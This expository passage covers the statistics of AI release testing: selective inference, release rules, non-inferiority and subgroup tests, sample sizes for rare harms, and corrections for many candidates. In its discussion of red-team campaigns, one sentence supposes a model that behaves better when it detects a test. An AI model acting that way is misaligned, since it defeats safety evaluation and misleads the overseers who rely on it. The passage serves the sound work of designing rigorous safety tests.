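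The method also requires knowing the selection rule. In *Sampling models for selective inference*, García Rasines and Young (2025) consider only rules that are known exactly or very precisely, and they call inference with a fully unknown rule ill-posed. If a developer decides partly on the score and partly on undocumented commercial pressure, there may be no conditional bound to compute.

The principle allows the ordinary release test, because the developer chose in advance what to test. It requires conditional coverage only for the question of how good the *released* model is, because that question arises only if the model passes.

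### Validity on average

Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2019), in *Inference on Winners*, consider a researcher who tries several policies and reports an interval for the one that performed best. They think the right kind of validity depends on the case. If the researcher recommends a particular policy to a government, it may be natural to report an interval that is valid given that recommendation. Over repeated cases in which researchers recommend a departure from the status quo, the intervals for that departure will then contain the true value at the stated rate. If intervals only need to be right on average over all the recommendations the researcher might have made, unconditional coverage is enough.

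An interval with conditional coverage for every possible winner also has unconditional coverage, so requiring only unconditional coverage allows intervals that are at least as precise. The gain is largest when no policy is clearly best, because conditional intervals can then be much wider than the alternatives, and their expected length is infinite. Andrews and colleagues construct hybrid intervals that limit the length but guarantee coverage only on average. When one policy is far ahead, the conditional intervals are nearly identical to the ordinary ones.

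A guarantee that holds on average can still fail when an inferior option wins, as in the simulation by Neufeld and colleagues. Andrews and colleagues found the same weakness in their hybrid intervals. Release decisions can have it too. Suppose a developer deploys the 6% candidate if it passes the point rule and the incumbent otherwise, and reports an upper bound for whichever model it deploys. Suppose also that the incumbent has been used for so long that its bound is never wrong. With a known standard error, the candidate passes in 20% of repetitions, and its bound is too low in a quarter of those. The developer's bounds are then right 95% of the time overall but only 75% of the time when it deploys the candidate.

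The 95% guarantee might satisfy the developer's head of evaluation, who is responsible for the reports on all of these decisions, but it is of little use to the candidate's users, because a candidate has users only if it passes.

### The Bayesian position

Bayesians describe what they know about a true value before the test as a probability distribution, the *prior*, and use the data to update it to a *posterior*. The statistician A. P. Dawid argued in 1994 that selection then makes no difference, because posteriors are "already fully conditioned on the data". Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s*, agrees that this claim is logical.

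A short calculation shows why. Let $\pi(\theta)$ now be the prior density of a model's true rate $\theta$, $f(y\mid\theta)$ the probability of a score $y$, and $\varphi(\theta)$ the probability that a model with that true rate passes. Among released models, the distribution of true rates is proportional to $\pi(\theta)\varphi(\theta)$, since models that pass more easily are over-represented. The probability of a passing score $y$, given that the model passed, is $f(y\mid\theta)/\varphi(\theta)$. Multiplying them gives

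$$\pi(\theta)\,\varphi(\theta)\times\frac{f(y\mid\theta)}{\varphi(\theta)}=\pi(\theta)\,f(y\mid\theta),$$

which is the posterior that ignores selection, before scaling. The conditional approach divides by $\varphi(\theta)$, and the Bayesian agrees, but also takes into account that the models which pass are a better group than the models which developers submit.

Senn illustrated this with simulated groups of ten drugs. The true effects had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the measurement noise had a variance of 4. He took a drug at random from each of 500 groups and the apparently best drug from each of another 500. In theory, the expected true effect is 0.2 times the measured effect, and the simulation gave 0.20 for the best drugs and 0.19 for the random ones. A drug with a measured effect of 3 therefore had an expected true effect of about 0.6, whether Senn had picked it at random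 or as the best of its group. The best drugs had higher measured effects, but the posterior already reduces those in proportion.

Decision analysts call the winner's curse the *optimizer's curse*, a term from Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). With three alternatives of equal true value, the highest estimate is on average 0.85 standard errors too high. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (Muehlhauser, 2011) quotes a figure of about two standard errors for 30 alternatives. With three alternatives, the average excess falls to 0.54 standard errors when the true values are one standard error apart, and to 0.21 when they are two apart. These last two figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction, because a simulation error in the original paper had understated them as 0.22 and 0.05.

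Their Bayesian remedy is to put a prior on all the true values, compute the posterior mean of each alternative, and choose by posterior mean instead of by raw estimate. An unbiased estimate is right on average over repeated estimates of the same true value. The decision-maker knows only the estimate, so she needs a figure that is right on average given that estimate. Using the posterior mean can change which alternative she chooses as well as the value she expects from it. In a comment under Muehlhauser's post, a reader imagines nine boxes that each hold 45 coins but have labels with large random errors, and a tenth box with a precise label of 50. One of the nine labels reads 60, and anyone who trusts it gets fewer coins than the tenth box holds. A developer faces a similar choice when one candidate model scores slightly higher than another but was tested on far fewer prompts.

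Dawid's argument depends on how the passing score came about. In Yekutieli's example, students' true ability has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their observed ability adds noise with the same variance. Students with an observed ability above 0 go to college. If a college student has an observed ability of 1, the professor should predict a true ability of 0.5, with no correction. The prediction is 0.10 if instead each student's true ability stays fixed and the observed ability is always drawn from the part of the distribution above 0. The calculation then lacks the factor $\varphi(\theta)$ for the group that passed, so nothing cancels. *Bayesian Selective Inference* (2020) describes this case as holding the true value fixed and drawing new data until selection occurs.

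AI developers can test one model on new prompts until it passes and publish only the last result. Suppose half of all models give harmful answers at a true rate of 6%, which is unsafe, and half at 3%, and a model passes the point rule with 16 harmful answers in 400. The chance that this model is unsafe is 27% if every developer tests its model once, but 68% if every developer retests and publishes in this way. A Bayesian who saw all the failed tests would need no special correction, because the failures would be part of the data.

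### Wrong priors

The main reply to the Bayesians is that their result depends on having the right prior. In Yekutieli's simulation of 100,000 values, intervals based on the true distribution contained 888 of the 932 selected values, or 95%, without any correction for selection. A flat prior, which treats all values as equally plausible, gives the ordinary intervals, which contained only 610. Statisticians often use flat priors because they seem neutral, and the flat prior did well over all 100,000 values. It failed on the selected ones because it did not reflect how rare large effects were.

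Estimating the prior from the data doesn't always solve this. Andrews and colleagues calibrated simulations to estimates of economic mobility in neighborhoods of the 50 largest US commuting zones and selected the neighborhoods with the highest estimates. The usual correction, which pulls the estimates towards a bell-shaped distribution fitted to the data, reduced but did not eliminate the bias. They explain that it removes the bias when the true effects follow that distribution, but may not otherwise.

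Senn also found that when drugs are chemically similar, so that their true effects cluster around an unknown group average, the posterior for the best drug depends on how many others there were and how well they did. In his numerical example, the best drug has a measured effect of 3 and the others average 1. If the drugs are unrelated, the posterior mean for the best one is 2. With 100 drugs, his formula gives anything from about 1.0 to 2.2, depending on how strongly the analyst assumes the effects cluster. These assumptions all imply the same prior for a single drug, so experience with single drugs can't show which is right. Twenty fine-tuned versions of one AI model also form such a cluster, and a developer who judges the best version by its own score alone is implicitly assuming that the versions are unrelated.

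Collecting more data may not remove the dependence on the prior. In ordinary problems, Bayesian and frequentist answers converge as the sample grows, because the data outweigh the prior. *Local asymptotics of selection models with applications in Bayesian selective inference* (2023) shows that this agreement does not hold under selection, and concludes that analysts must reconsider the conventional priors if they want their posteriors to have the right error rates over repeated use.

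Dawid drew a similar lesson, that Bayesians who dislike the conclusion should think carefully about the prior that produces it. Senn (2013), in *Dawid's Selection Paradox*, suggests that a prior with an extra level for the group partly restores the frequentist intuition, and does not claim that either side is wrong. For AI releases, the objection about priors seems strong. The natural source of a prior is the record of earlier models, which may be a poor guide to a model trained in a new way, and the developer has an interest in choosing an optimistic prior. A posterior is still useful if the developer states the prior and lets others vary it. Nobody can avoid the issue entirely, because the share of released models that are unsafe also depends on a prior, the share of submitted models that are unsafe.

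### Which guarantee suits whom

A developer with one candidate and one planned test should guarantee a limit on the false-release rate. Of these guarantees, only this one concerns exactly the decision the developer has to make, and it doesn't depend on anyone else's models. The developer should report the test's power alongside it, since a pass means little if safe models rarely pass. With several candidates, the developer should instead guarantee a limit on the family-wise error rate, which also limits the chance that the process ends with an unsafe release.

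For a regulator who sees many releases, the unsafe share or the false discovery rate is more informative, because a 5% false-release rate is compatible with almost any proportion of unsafe models on the market. A regulator that knows the pass rate can calculate an upper limit on the unsafe share without knowing the mix of submissions. At most 5% of all submissions can be false releases on average, so if 54.5% of submissions pass, no more than about 9% of the released models should be unsafe. If only 10.5% pass, the limit is 48%. The calculation is unreliable if developers don't report failed tests, because the pass rate then looks higher than it is. A regulator with a limit on total harm could use the marginal deployment risk instead, but should report the selective risk with it, because many rejections can keep the marginal risk low even when the few released models are dangerous.

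A false-release rate is of little use to the user of a single released model, because it is the probability, before testing, that an unsafe model would be released. To tell the user how often the model will give harmful answers, the developer should report a bound with conditional coverage, even if that bound is above the limit the model passed. Calculating the probability that the model is unsafe requires a base rate for unsafe models and the number of times the developer tested the model.

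## Writing and sizing the release test

A false-release rate is simplest to limit when a developer has one candidate and freezes the model, system prompt and filters before testing. A tester then runs this system once on prompts that nobody used to build or tune it. The developer also has to choose a release rule and how many prompts to use. Testing several candidates, or one candidate several times, requires further corrections, which the next section covers.

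### Three release rules

A third rule, which can sound as careful as the point rule and the bound rule, is to release the model unless the test shows that it is harmful. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) call this "no detected harm" in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*. In the running example, the tester would start from the hypothesis that the true rate of harmful answers is 5% or less and hold the model back only if the observed rate was significantly higher. At the 5% significance level, that takes 28 harmful answers in 400, so a model with 27 (6.75%) would pass.

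If the tester knows the standard error $\sigma$, the normal approximation gives the following for a true rate $p$ and a limit $c$, with $z=1.645$:

| Rule | Release if | Chance of release |
|---|---|---|
| No harm detected | score $-\,z\sigma < c$ | $\Phi\left(\frac{c-p}{\sigma}+z\right)$ |
| Point rule | score $< c$ | $\Phi\left(\frac{c-p}{\sigma}\right)$ |
| Bound rule | score $+\,z\sigma < c$ | $\Phi\left(\frac{c-p}{\sigma}-z\right)$ |

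For a model above the limit, $c-p$ is negative. A noisier test has a larger $\sigma$, which moves the fraction towards zero and makes all three rules easier for that model to pass. What differs is the ceiling. As the noise grows, the chance of release approaches 95% under "no harm detected", 50% under the point rule and 5% under the bound rule. Exact calculation gives these chances of releasing the 6% model:

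| Prompts | No harm detected | Point rule | Bound rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 92% | 28% | 1.5% |
| 400 | 77% | 17% | 0.4% |
| 1,600 | 49% | 4% | under 0.1% |

The safe 3% model passes "no harm detected" almost every time at all three test sizes. Under the bound rule it passes 19%, 58% and 99% of the time. A developer who tests too little therefore risks having good models fail under the bound rule, but runs almost no such risk under "no harm detected".

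Zhang and colleagues give an example with a larger harm. An update lowers a score by 0.20, the developer tolerates a loss of up to 0.05, and the standard error is 0.10. The update has a 0.558 probability of release under the "no harm detected" rule and a 0.00083 probability under the bound rule. Doubling the standard error raises these probabilities to 0.81 and 0.008.

A "no harm detected" rule controls the error of rejecting models that are within the limit. That suits someone who must justify a penalty, but it is a poor guarantee for a release, because a small test is likely to find no harm whether the model is safe or unsafe. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* makes the same point about experiments on whether a model helps people do harm. If the difference between people with and without the model isn't significant, the researchers should test whether it lies inside bounds they set beforehand,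 rather than simply report "no significant difference".

### Comparison with the incumbent

Many candidates replace a model already in use, and the developer wants to know whether the new one is worse. No finite test can prove that two models are equally safe, but a *non-inferiority test* can check whether the loss is within a margin, the largest loss the developer will accept. The developer releases the candidate only if the confidence bound on the loss is inside the margin. This applies the bound rule to a difference. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) explains that a developer might accept a small loss because the candidate may be cheaper, simpler or easier to interpret.

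Conventions vary slightly. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of decision models, tests non-inferiority at a one-sided level of 2.5%, which is the same as requiring the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval to lie below the margin. It uses *equivalence* only for a difference that is small in both directions. A release test for harm needs only one direction, because a much safer candidate is not a reason to block release.

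The choice of margin matters more than the level. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* bases the margin on the smallest difference of practical interest, or on an already stated tolerance, and fixes it before seeing the data. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) also fixes its margins in advance, but sets each to at least two standard errors of the original model's score to avoid implausibly tight margins. In a release test, such a minimum would bring back the problem with "no harm detected", because a developer could get a wider margin by running fewer prompts. Zhang and colleagues advise basing tolerances on what they mean in the application, not on the uncertainty of the release candidate.

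A margin relative to the incumbent can also let the harm rate drift upward. If five successive updates pass, each two percentage points worse than the last, a harm rate of 3% becomes 13%. Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing every release with one fixed reference model or capping the total loss across releases. A fixed limit on the harm rate, such as 5%, avoids the problem. It also works when the incumbent was never safe, in which case non-inferiority is little evidence of safety.

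In a comparison, the tester can give both models the same prompts, so the difficulty of each prompt affects both models and largely cancels out. Suppose the candidate and the incumbent both have a true rate of 3% and the margin is two points. If the tester uses 400 separate prompts for each model, the standard error of the difference is about 1.2 points and the candidate passes the bound rule only half the time. If both models answer the same 400 prompts and exactly one model responds harmfully on 2% of them, the standard error is 0.7 points and the candidate passes about 88% of the time.

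Pairing can also reduce the amount of grading. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) estimates the change in accuracy between two versions of a model. When both versions give the same final answer to a prompt, the difference is zero, so nobody has to grade that answer. This works for questions with short answers, but two chatbots' replies to a harmful request will seldom match, so somebody usually has to grade both.

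### When every subgroup must pass

A developer may want the model to be safe in each of eight languages, not just on average. If the developer releases the model only when it passes a separate test in every language, each test can use the full 5% level, rather than the stricter level used to control the family-wise error rate. Statisticians call this an *intersection-union test*. Releasing the model only in the languages where it passes is a different decision, which a later section covers.

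If the model is unsafe, its true rate is at or above the limit in at least one language, say Polish. The developer can release it only if it passes the Polish test, which a model with that true rate does at most 5% of the time. So the developer releases an unsafe model at most 5% of the time. This holds even if the eight results aren't independent.

The US drug regulator accepts the same reasoning. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells's summary of its guidance, *FDA explains how to use secondary endpoints in clinical trials*, a trial that must succeed on both of two endpoints needs no adjustment for having two, but a trial that can succeed on either one needs a plan to account for this.

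Each language's test has to keep the 5% level because a model may be at the limit in only one language. A model that is very safe in seven languages and at the limit in Polish would pass the other seven tests almost every time, so it would be released about as often as it passed the Polish test. A model at the limit in two languages would pass both tests only 0.25% of the time if the results were independent, but relaxing each test for that reason could raise the first model's chance of release above 5%.

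A developer who publishes eight upper bounds has to split the error allowance among them to claim that all eight are correct, but not to decide whether to release the model. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) sets separate limits on several kinds of error, including errors in amounts, identifiers and currencies, and notes that simultaneous coverage requires such a split.

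The intersection-union test reduces power. With 400 prompts in each language, a model with a 3% rate in every language passes any one test 58% of the time, but passes all eight only about 1% of the time if the results are independent. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 1,180 prompts per language, or 9,400 in total. Power is higher when results are positively correlated. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues with 32 subgroups, a safe model passed 24% of the time when the results were independent and 96% of the time when the same random draws determined the results in every subgroup.

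The same paper simulated harmful candidates. Each subgroup had 512 items, the tolerance was a loss of 0.02, and the candidate was better than the incumbent in every subgroup except one, where it lost 0.022. These are the shares of 20,000 trials in which each rule released it:

| Rule | 1 subgroup | 8 subgroups | 32 subgroups |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harm detected | 92.7% | 98.9% | 99.7% |
| Point rule | 41.2% | 40.6% | 40.9% |
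| Intersection-union test | 2.9% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

The first row rises because the "no harm detected" rule in this simulation corrects for the number of subgroups. The correction protects safe models from false alarms by requiring stronger evidence of harm in each subgroup, which also makes it easier for harmful models to pass. Adding a multiplicity correction to this rule therefore makes the test more lenient, even if the intent was to make it stricter.

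The candidate in this simulation exceeds the tolerance by only about a quarter of a standard error, which is nearly the hardest case for any rule, and releasing it would do little damage. But the "no harm detected" rule isn't much better with worse candidates. By the normal approximation, with 32 subgroups, the loss in the harmed subgroup would have to be about 0.046, more than twice the tolerance, for the rule to block the candidate half the time.

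### What to fix before the test

The guarantee holds only if the results can't influence the rule. Zhang and colleagues set out a procedure in five stages:

1. Keep an exact copy of the incumbent. Define the subgroups, the scoring, the tolerances, the unit of sampling and the allowed error rate.
2. Use development data for all searching and tuning, then freeze one candidate.
3. Run the incumbent and the candidate on the same certification items, which are new to both the search and the tuning, and keep the results in pairs.
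4. Apply the test. If the candidate passes, release it. Otherwise keep the incumbent and end the attempt.
5. Record the candidate, the rule, the sample sizes and the outcome, including failures. Use a third set of data to describe performance.

If the threshold isn't fixed in advance, a developer that sees 14 harmful answers in 400 can raise the limit to 6% so that the candidate passes. Similarly, a developer that hasn't agreed beforehand to fall back on the incumbent after a failure will be tempted to patch the candidate and test it again on the same prompts. The 5% error guarantee then no longer holds. Zhang and colleagues treat a repaired candidate as a new attempt that needs either new data or a sequential design that the developer declared in advance.

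Kaur points out that a harm rate depends on the grader as well as the model, since a stricter judge who flags borderline answers will find a higher rate. The tester also has to say what counts as one trial. Kaur's example is the Claude 2 model card, in which Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 held-out prompts had produced a response worse than a standard refusal. The exact 95% interval for that share is 0.3% to 3.1%. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, and the card did not give the number of bad responses among the 1,640, so readers can't calculate the rate per response, which is the rate users would experience.

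Before testing, the tester should fix which population the items come from, how many to use and when to stop. Otherwise a tester who sees 13 harmful answers in 400 can add prompts until the bound falls below 5%. An outsider can't easily check any of this afterwards. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes that national AI safety institutes hold the plans in restricted registries, which would prevent later changes without publishing the details of dangerous tests.

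### How many prompts

The bound rule fixes the false-release rate, so the number of prompts determines the power. By the normal approximation, the required number is

$$n=\left(\frac{z_\alpha\sqrt{c(1-c)}+z_\beta\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{c-p}\right)^2,$$

where $c$ is the limit, $p$ is the true rate of a safe model that the developer would like to pass, $z_\alpha$ is 1.645 for a 5% false-release rate, and $z_\beta$ is 0.84 for 80% power or 1.645 for 95%. For a 5% limit and a model at 3%, this gives 630 prompts for 80% power and about 1,020 for 95%. With 630 prompts the model passes if it gives 22 harmful answers or fewer.

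The number of prompts needed depends most on the distance between the model's true failure rate and the limit, because it grows roughly with the inverse square of that distance. For 80% power, a model at 1% needs about 120 prompts, one at 2% about 250, and one at 4% about 2,740. A developer can often reduce the number of prompts more by making the model safer than by negotiating a less strict significance level.

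These sample sizes assume independent prompts. For groups of similar prompts, Kaur multiplies the sample size by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the size of a group and $\rho$ is the correlation within it. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the required number of prompts rises from 630 to about 1,200.

The smallest possible test allows no harmful answers at all. A model exactly at the limit $c$ gives none in $n$ prompts with probability $(1-c)^n$, so the tester needs

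$$n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-c)}.$$

For a 5% limit, this is 59 prompts. *RubricWorld* (2026), a paper on automated graders, uses the formula as a check before testing and labels a requirement "unsupported" if the sample is too small to establish it even with a perfect result. The check is worth copying because it takes almost no effort and catches tests that no model could pass.

But a model that gives harmful answers to 3% of prompts has only a 17% chance of passing a 59-prompt test that allows no harmful answers. If the tester allows one harmful answer in 93 prompts, or two in 124, the false-release rate stays below 5% and safe models are more likely to pass. Zero-failure tests suit harms so serious that the developer would investigate a single case anyway.

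How the bound is computed can matter as much as the number of prompts. Zhang and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality for some of their tests because it works for any score with a known range. With 400 graded answers, it adds 6.1 percentage points to the measured rate of harmful answers, so even a model with no harmful answers would fail a 5% limit. The exact binomial bound, which uses the fact that each answer is either harmful or not, would pass a model with 12 harmful answers.

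### Rare harms

Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 test results without a failure, according to both Kaur and *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that showing a rate below one in a billion would take about three billion runs without a failure.

Kaur asks a slightly different question, which is how far a clean result should change someone's mind. Compare an unsafe model with harm rate $p$ to an acceptable one with a lower rate $rp$. The chance of $n$ clean answers is $(1-p)^n$ for the first and $(1-rp)^n$ for the second. A clean result therefore multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by

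$$\Lambda=\left(\frac{1-p}{1-rp}\right)^n.$$

If the developer needs this factor to be at most $\tau$, solving for $n$ gives

$$n\ge\frac{\ln\tau}{\ln\frac{1-p}{1-rp}}\approx\frac{-\ln\tau}{p(1-r)}.$$

If the harm rate $p$ is 1% and $r$ is one half, 138 clean answers halve the odds and 458 divide them by ten. If $p is 1 in 1,000 and $r$ is unchanged, clean answers to all 520 prompts in the public benchmark AdvBench only multiply the odds by 0.77.

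By the same formula, a laboratory that can run at most $N$ independent prompts can't get the factor $\tau$ from a clean result for harms rarer than about $-\ln\tau/(N(1-r))$. With 100,000 prompts, and asking only that the odds be halved, this limit is 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular danger is below the limit, since nobody has measured the rates for the most catastrophic ones. If one is, the developer needs another kind of evidence, because any benchmark the laboratory could run would come back clean for safe and unsafe models alike.

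The threshold $\tau$ can come from costs. Let $L$ be the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of delaying a safe one, and let $O$ be the odds before the test that the model is unsafe. Releasing has the lower expected cost when the odds after the test are at most $1/L$, so

$$\tau=\frac{1}{L\,O}.$$

If an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as a delay and a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, $\tau$ is 0.01. Meeting it takes 915 clean answers at a harm rate of 1%, 9,204 at 1 in 1,000 and 92,097 at 1 in 10,000. The prior has less influence than the choice of $r$, because the requirement changes only with the logarithm of the prior odds. At a harm rate of 1%, the test needs 478 clean answers if one model in ten is unsafe and 1,351 if nine in ten are. Distinguishing a model with a 1% harm rate from one with a 0.9% rate takes about five times as many clean answers as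 distinguishing it from one with a 0.5% rate.

Failed red-team campaigns can also move a model across the release boundary, without more prompts being added to the test. Kaur illustrates the calculation with invented rates. Suppose a skilled red team succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign then divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine, and two divide them by 81. If the team would instead have broken 85% of acceptable models, five failed campaigns together divide the odds by less than eight. Each campaign must start fresh and counts once, however many prompts it contains. To estimate its success rate against unsafe models, the team has to attack a model known to be dangerous, and Kaur found that almost no laboratory reports doing so. A model that behaves better when it detects a test would also make a failed campaign look more informative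 than it is.

For tasks with several steps, how much risk a clean result rules out depends on what happens after a failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers an AI agent that must pass four milestones to complete something dangerous. The tester starts it ten times at each milestone, and it fails all 40 times. At 97.5% confidence, the upper limit on the agent's chance of success in deployment stays within 1% for at least 169 attempts if each failure sends it back to the beginning, but for only ten if it keeps its progress.

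This is because, with a small success probability $p$ at each of $k$ milestones, the chance of finishing within $B$ attempts is roughly $Bp^k$ in the first case and $(Bp)^k/k!$ in the second, and the second chance grows much faster with $B$. Both figures also assume that the agent is no more likely to pass a milestone in deployment than from the tester's prepared starting points, an assumption the test can't check.

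### Guard bands

Engineers who inspect manufactured parts have dealt with the same problem for decades. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), which reproduces the international guide JCGM 106, distinguishes the *tolerance limit* on the true value from the *acceptance limit* on the measured value. The gap between them is the *guard band*. The point rule is "simple acceptance", in which the two limits coincide. The bound rule is like "guarded acceptance", which uses a stricter acceptance limit, and "no harm detected" is like "guarded rejection", which uses a looser one.

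The guide illustrates guarded rejection with speeding tickets. If the limit is 100 km/h and the radar has a standard error of 2%, the police need a reading of about 107 km/h to be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding. This rule puts the burden of proof on the police or, in a release test, on whoever suspects the model.

Metrologists call the two errors *consumer's risk*, accepting a bad item, and *producer's risk*, rejecting a good one. In one of the guide's examples, a machine makes 100 resistors, of which 90 are within tolerance. Inspection with a guard band accepts 83 good resistors and one bad one. The guide puts the consumer's risk at 1% because it divides the one bad accepted resistor by all 100 made. The false-release rate in the sense used here is 10%, since one of the ten bad resistors passed, and the unsafe share among those released is 1.2%, or one of the 84 accepted. Anyone who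 takes a consumer's risk figure from an engineering standard should check which denominator it uses.

The guard band in this example is half a standard error wide, compared with 1.645 standard errors for the bound rule. The factory can use such a narrow band because it has measured a large sample of its output with a very accurate instrument and knows that most resistors are good. An AI developer can't measure its models this way, so it has to protect itself against the worst case.

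Wider bands waste more good parts. In the guide's ball-bearing example, about 4% of bearings are out of tolerance, and the manufacturer wants at most 0.1% of production to be bad bearings that pass. To achieve this, it must scrap good bearings equal to 7.5% of production, nearly two thirds of everything it rejects.

### Good models that fail

The main objection to the bound rule is that it blocks good models, and an experiment by Zhang and colleagues appears to confirm this. They trained small neural networks to recognize handwritten digits, trained them further, and blended the old and new versions to produce candidates. A candidate could replace the incumbent only if its accuracy was no more than three points lower on each of the ten digits. The candidate failed in all five runs. In a second series, the further training raised average accuracy from 94.8% to 95.9%, but every candidate still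 failed.

No candidate could have passed, because the incumbent was already right about 95% of the time and the test required a far larger improvement than the remaining five points. It had 35 to 37 images of each digit and used Hoeffding's inequality, which for 36 images requires an observed improvement of about 38 points. Zhang and colleagues calculate that even reducing the margin of error to three points would take about 6,658 images per digit, and the whole data set has 1,797. The experiment checks that the fallback works, but it provides little evidence about how often a well-designed test would reject good models. *RubricWorld*'s check would have flagged the design before anyone trained a network.

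A more powerful test would need much less data. If the old and new networks were equally accurate and exactly one of them was right on 4% of images, the normal approximation for paired results implies that about 600 images per digit would give the new network an 80% chance of passing all ten tests. That is still several times more than the data set contains, but a company could collect that many.

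How serious this objection is depends on how easily the developer can get more data. With a single limit of 5%, the safe model has a 42% chance of failing the test with 400 prompts, 20% with 630 and 5% with about 1,020. A developer who can train a chatbot can afford 600 more prompts. When there are many subgroups or the harm is very rare, enough data may not be available at a reasonable price. The developer then has to find better evidence, build a safer candidate or argue openly for a looser limit. Switching to a "no harm detected" rule would release the safe models, but it would also release nearly every other model.

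Keeping the incumbent can also harm users. If the candidate's true rate of harmful answers is 3% and the incumbent's is 6%, users get twice as many harmful answers when the candidate fails the test. The non-inferiority guarantee doesn't count this as an error, because it covers only the release of a model that is worse than the incumbent by more than the allowed margin. A developer with doubts about its current model should test that model against the same fixed limit and decide beforehand what to do if both models fail.

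## Accounting for many candidates and repeated attempts

A developer usually has several models to test. Fine-tuning produces a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, and the developer can combine each with different system prompts and filters. If a candidate fails, the developer will usually change it and test it again. Every additional candidate or attempt is another chance for an unsafe model to pass.

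If ten candidates all have a true rate of 6% and their scores are independent, each passes the point rule 17% of the time with 400 prompts, so at least one passes 85% of the time. (The normal approximation gives 20% and 89%.) The lowest of the ten scores is 4.2% on average, which is below the 5% limit. Under the bound rule, at least one of these candidates passes only 4.3% of the time. But if all ten have a true rate of exactly 5%, at least one passes the bound rule 30% of the time, compared with 3.6% for a single candidate.

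### Correlated candidates

For $K$ independent candidates with the same true rate $p$ and standard error $\sigma$, the best score is on average $p-\sigma\kappa_K$, where $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ independent standard normal variables. The value of $\kappa_K$ is 1.54 for ten candidates and 2.51 for a hundred. The best of a hundred models with a true rate of 6% would therefore score about 3%, which is the true rate of the safe model.

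Real candidates are seldom independent. Checkpoints from one training run tend to fail on the same prompts, so their scores rise and fall together when the tester draws different prompts. de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña (2026), in *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks*, derive the bias for models tested on shared items, and correlation enters their formula through the covariance of the scores. If every pair of scores has the same correlation $\rho$, the result is simple. Each candidate's error has a part common to all of them and a part of its own. The common part averages to zero and has no effect on which candidate wins. The candidate's own part has standard error $\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$, so

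$$E[\text{best score}]=p-\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}\;\kappa_K.$$

The normal approximation gives these figures for ten candidates at 6%:

| Correlation between scores | Average best score | At least one passes the point rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.2% | 89% |
| 0.5 | 4.7% | 62% |
| 0.8 | 5.2% | 43% |
| 1 | 6.0% | 20% |

Even at a correlation of 0.8, ten candidates are more than twice as likely as one to produce a false release. De la Pena and colleagues also prove that differences in the true rates can only reduce the bias. The worst case is therefore independent candidates with equal true rates, and a developer who doesn't know the correlation can plan for it.

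### Corrections across candidates

The simplest remedy is to use development data to choose one candidate and then test only that one, as in the five-stage procedure of Zhang and colleagues. The test keeps its 5% false-release rate no matter how many candidates the developer compared beforehand, as long as the certification prompts aren't reworded copies of the development prompts.

Alternatively, the developer can test all the candidates on the certification prompts and divide the error level among them. If a 5% level is divided equally among ten candidates, each must pass at the 0.5% level. Each unsafe candidate then has at most a 0.5% chance of passing, so the chance that any unsafe candidate passes is at most the sum, 5%. This limit holds however the scores are correlated, but the tests are stricter than necessary when the correlation is high. The shares can also be unequal. Zhang and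 colleagues let the developer set them from development data, so a favourite could get 4% and the other nine could share the remaining 1%.

At the 0.5% level, a candidate passes the 400-prompt test only if it gives nine or fewer harmful answers, and the chance of passing for a model that answers harmfully 3% of the time falls from 58% to 24%. Reaching 80% power takes about 630 prompts for one candidate, 1,240 for ten and 1,850 for a hundred. The number of prompts grows slowly because dividing the error level by ten moves the cut-off by less than one standard error.

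Which remedy is better depends on the candidates. Suppose one of ten independent candidates has a failure rate of 3%, the rest have a rate of 6%, and the developer has 800 prompts. If the developer uses 400 prompts to choose a candidate and the other 400 to test it, the choice finds the safe candidate 89% of the time, and that candidate then passes 58% of the time, so it is released 51% of the time. Dividing the error level, by testing all ten on all 800 prompts at the 0.5% level, releases the safe candidate 55% of the time. The results are similar, but the first method requires grading 4,400 answers and the second 8,000. If all ten candidates were safe and independent, dividing the error level would do much better, because at least one would pass a 400-prompt test 93% of the time.

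A third method tests the candidates in a fixed order, each at the full 5% level, and stops at the first failure. The developer may release any candidate that passed before that. The 5% doesn't need to be divided among the candidates. Suppose the fourth candidate is the first unsafe one. The developer can release an unsafe candidate only if the fourth one passes, which happens at most 5% of the time. The order has to be based on development data or knowledge of the candidates, not on the certification results.

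A fixed order helps a developer choose how far to go along a range of candidates, but it doesn't make it easier to release something, since the first candidate still has to pass. A developer might have a safety filter with ten settings, from very strict to permissive. The strictest setting blocks many harmless requests but will almost certainly pass. The developer tests that one first, moves to more permissive settings until one fails, and releases the last one that passed. If an unsafe setting is near the front of the order, the guarantee still holds but the procedure stops early.

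All of these methods are cases of Learn-then-Test, a framework by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues. The developer uses one set of data to produce the candidates, which may be different models or different settings of one model. The tester computes a p-value for each candidate, as in a single test, and then uses any procedure that controls the family-wise error rate to decide which candidates pass. The developer may choose any candidate that passes, even on the basis of the certification scores. If a candidate has to meet several limits, its p-value is the largest of the p-values for the individual limits.

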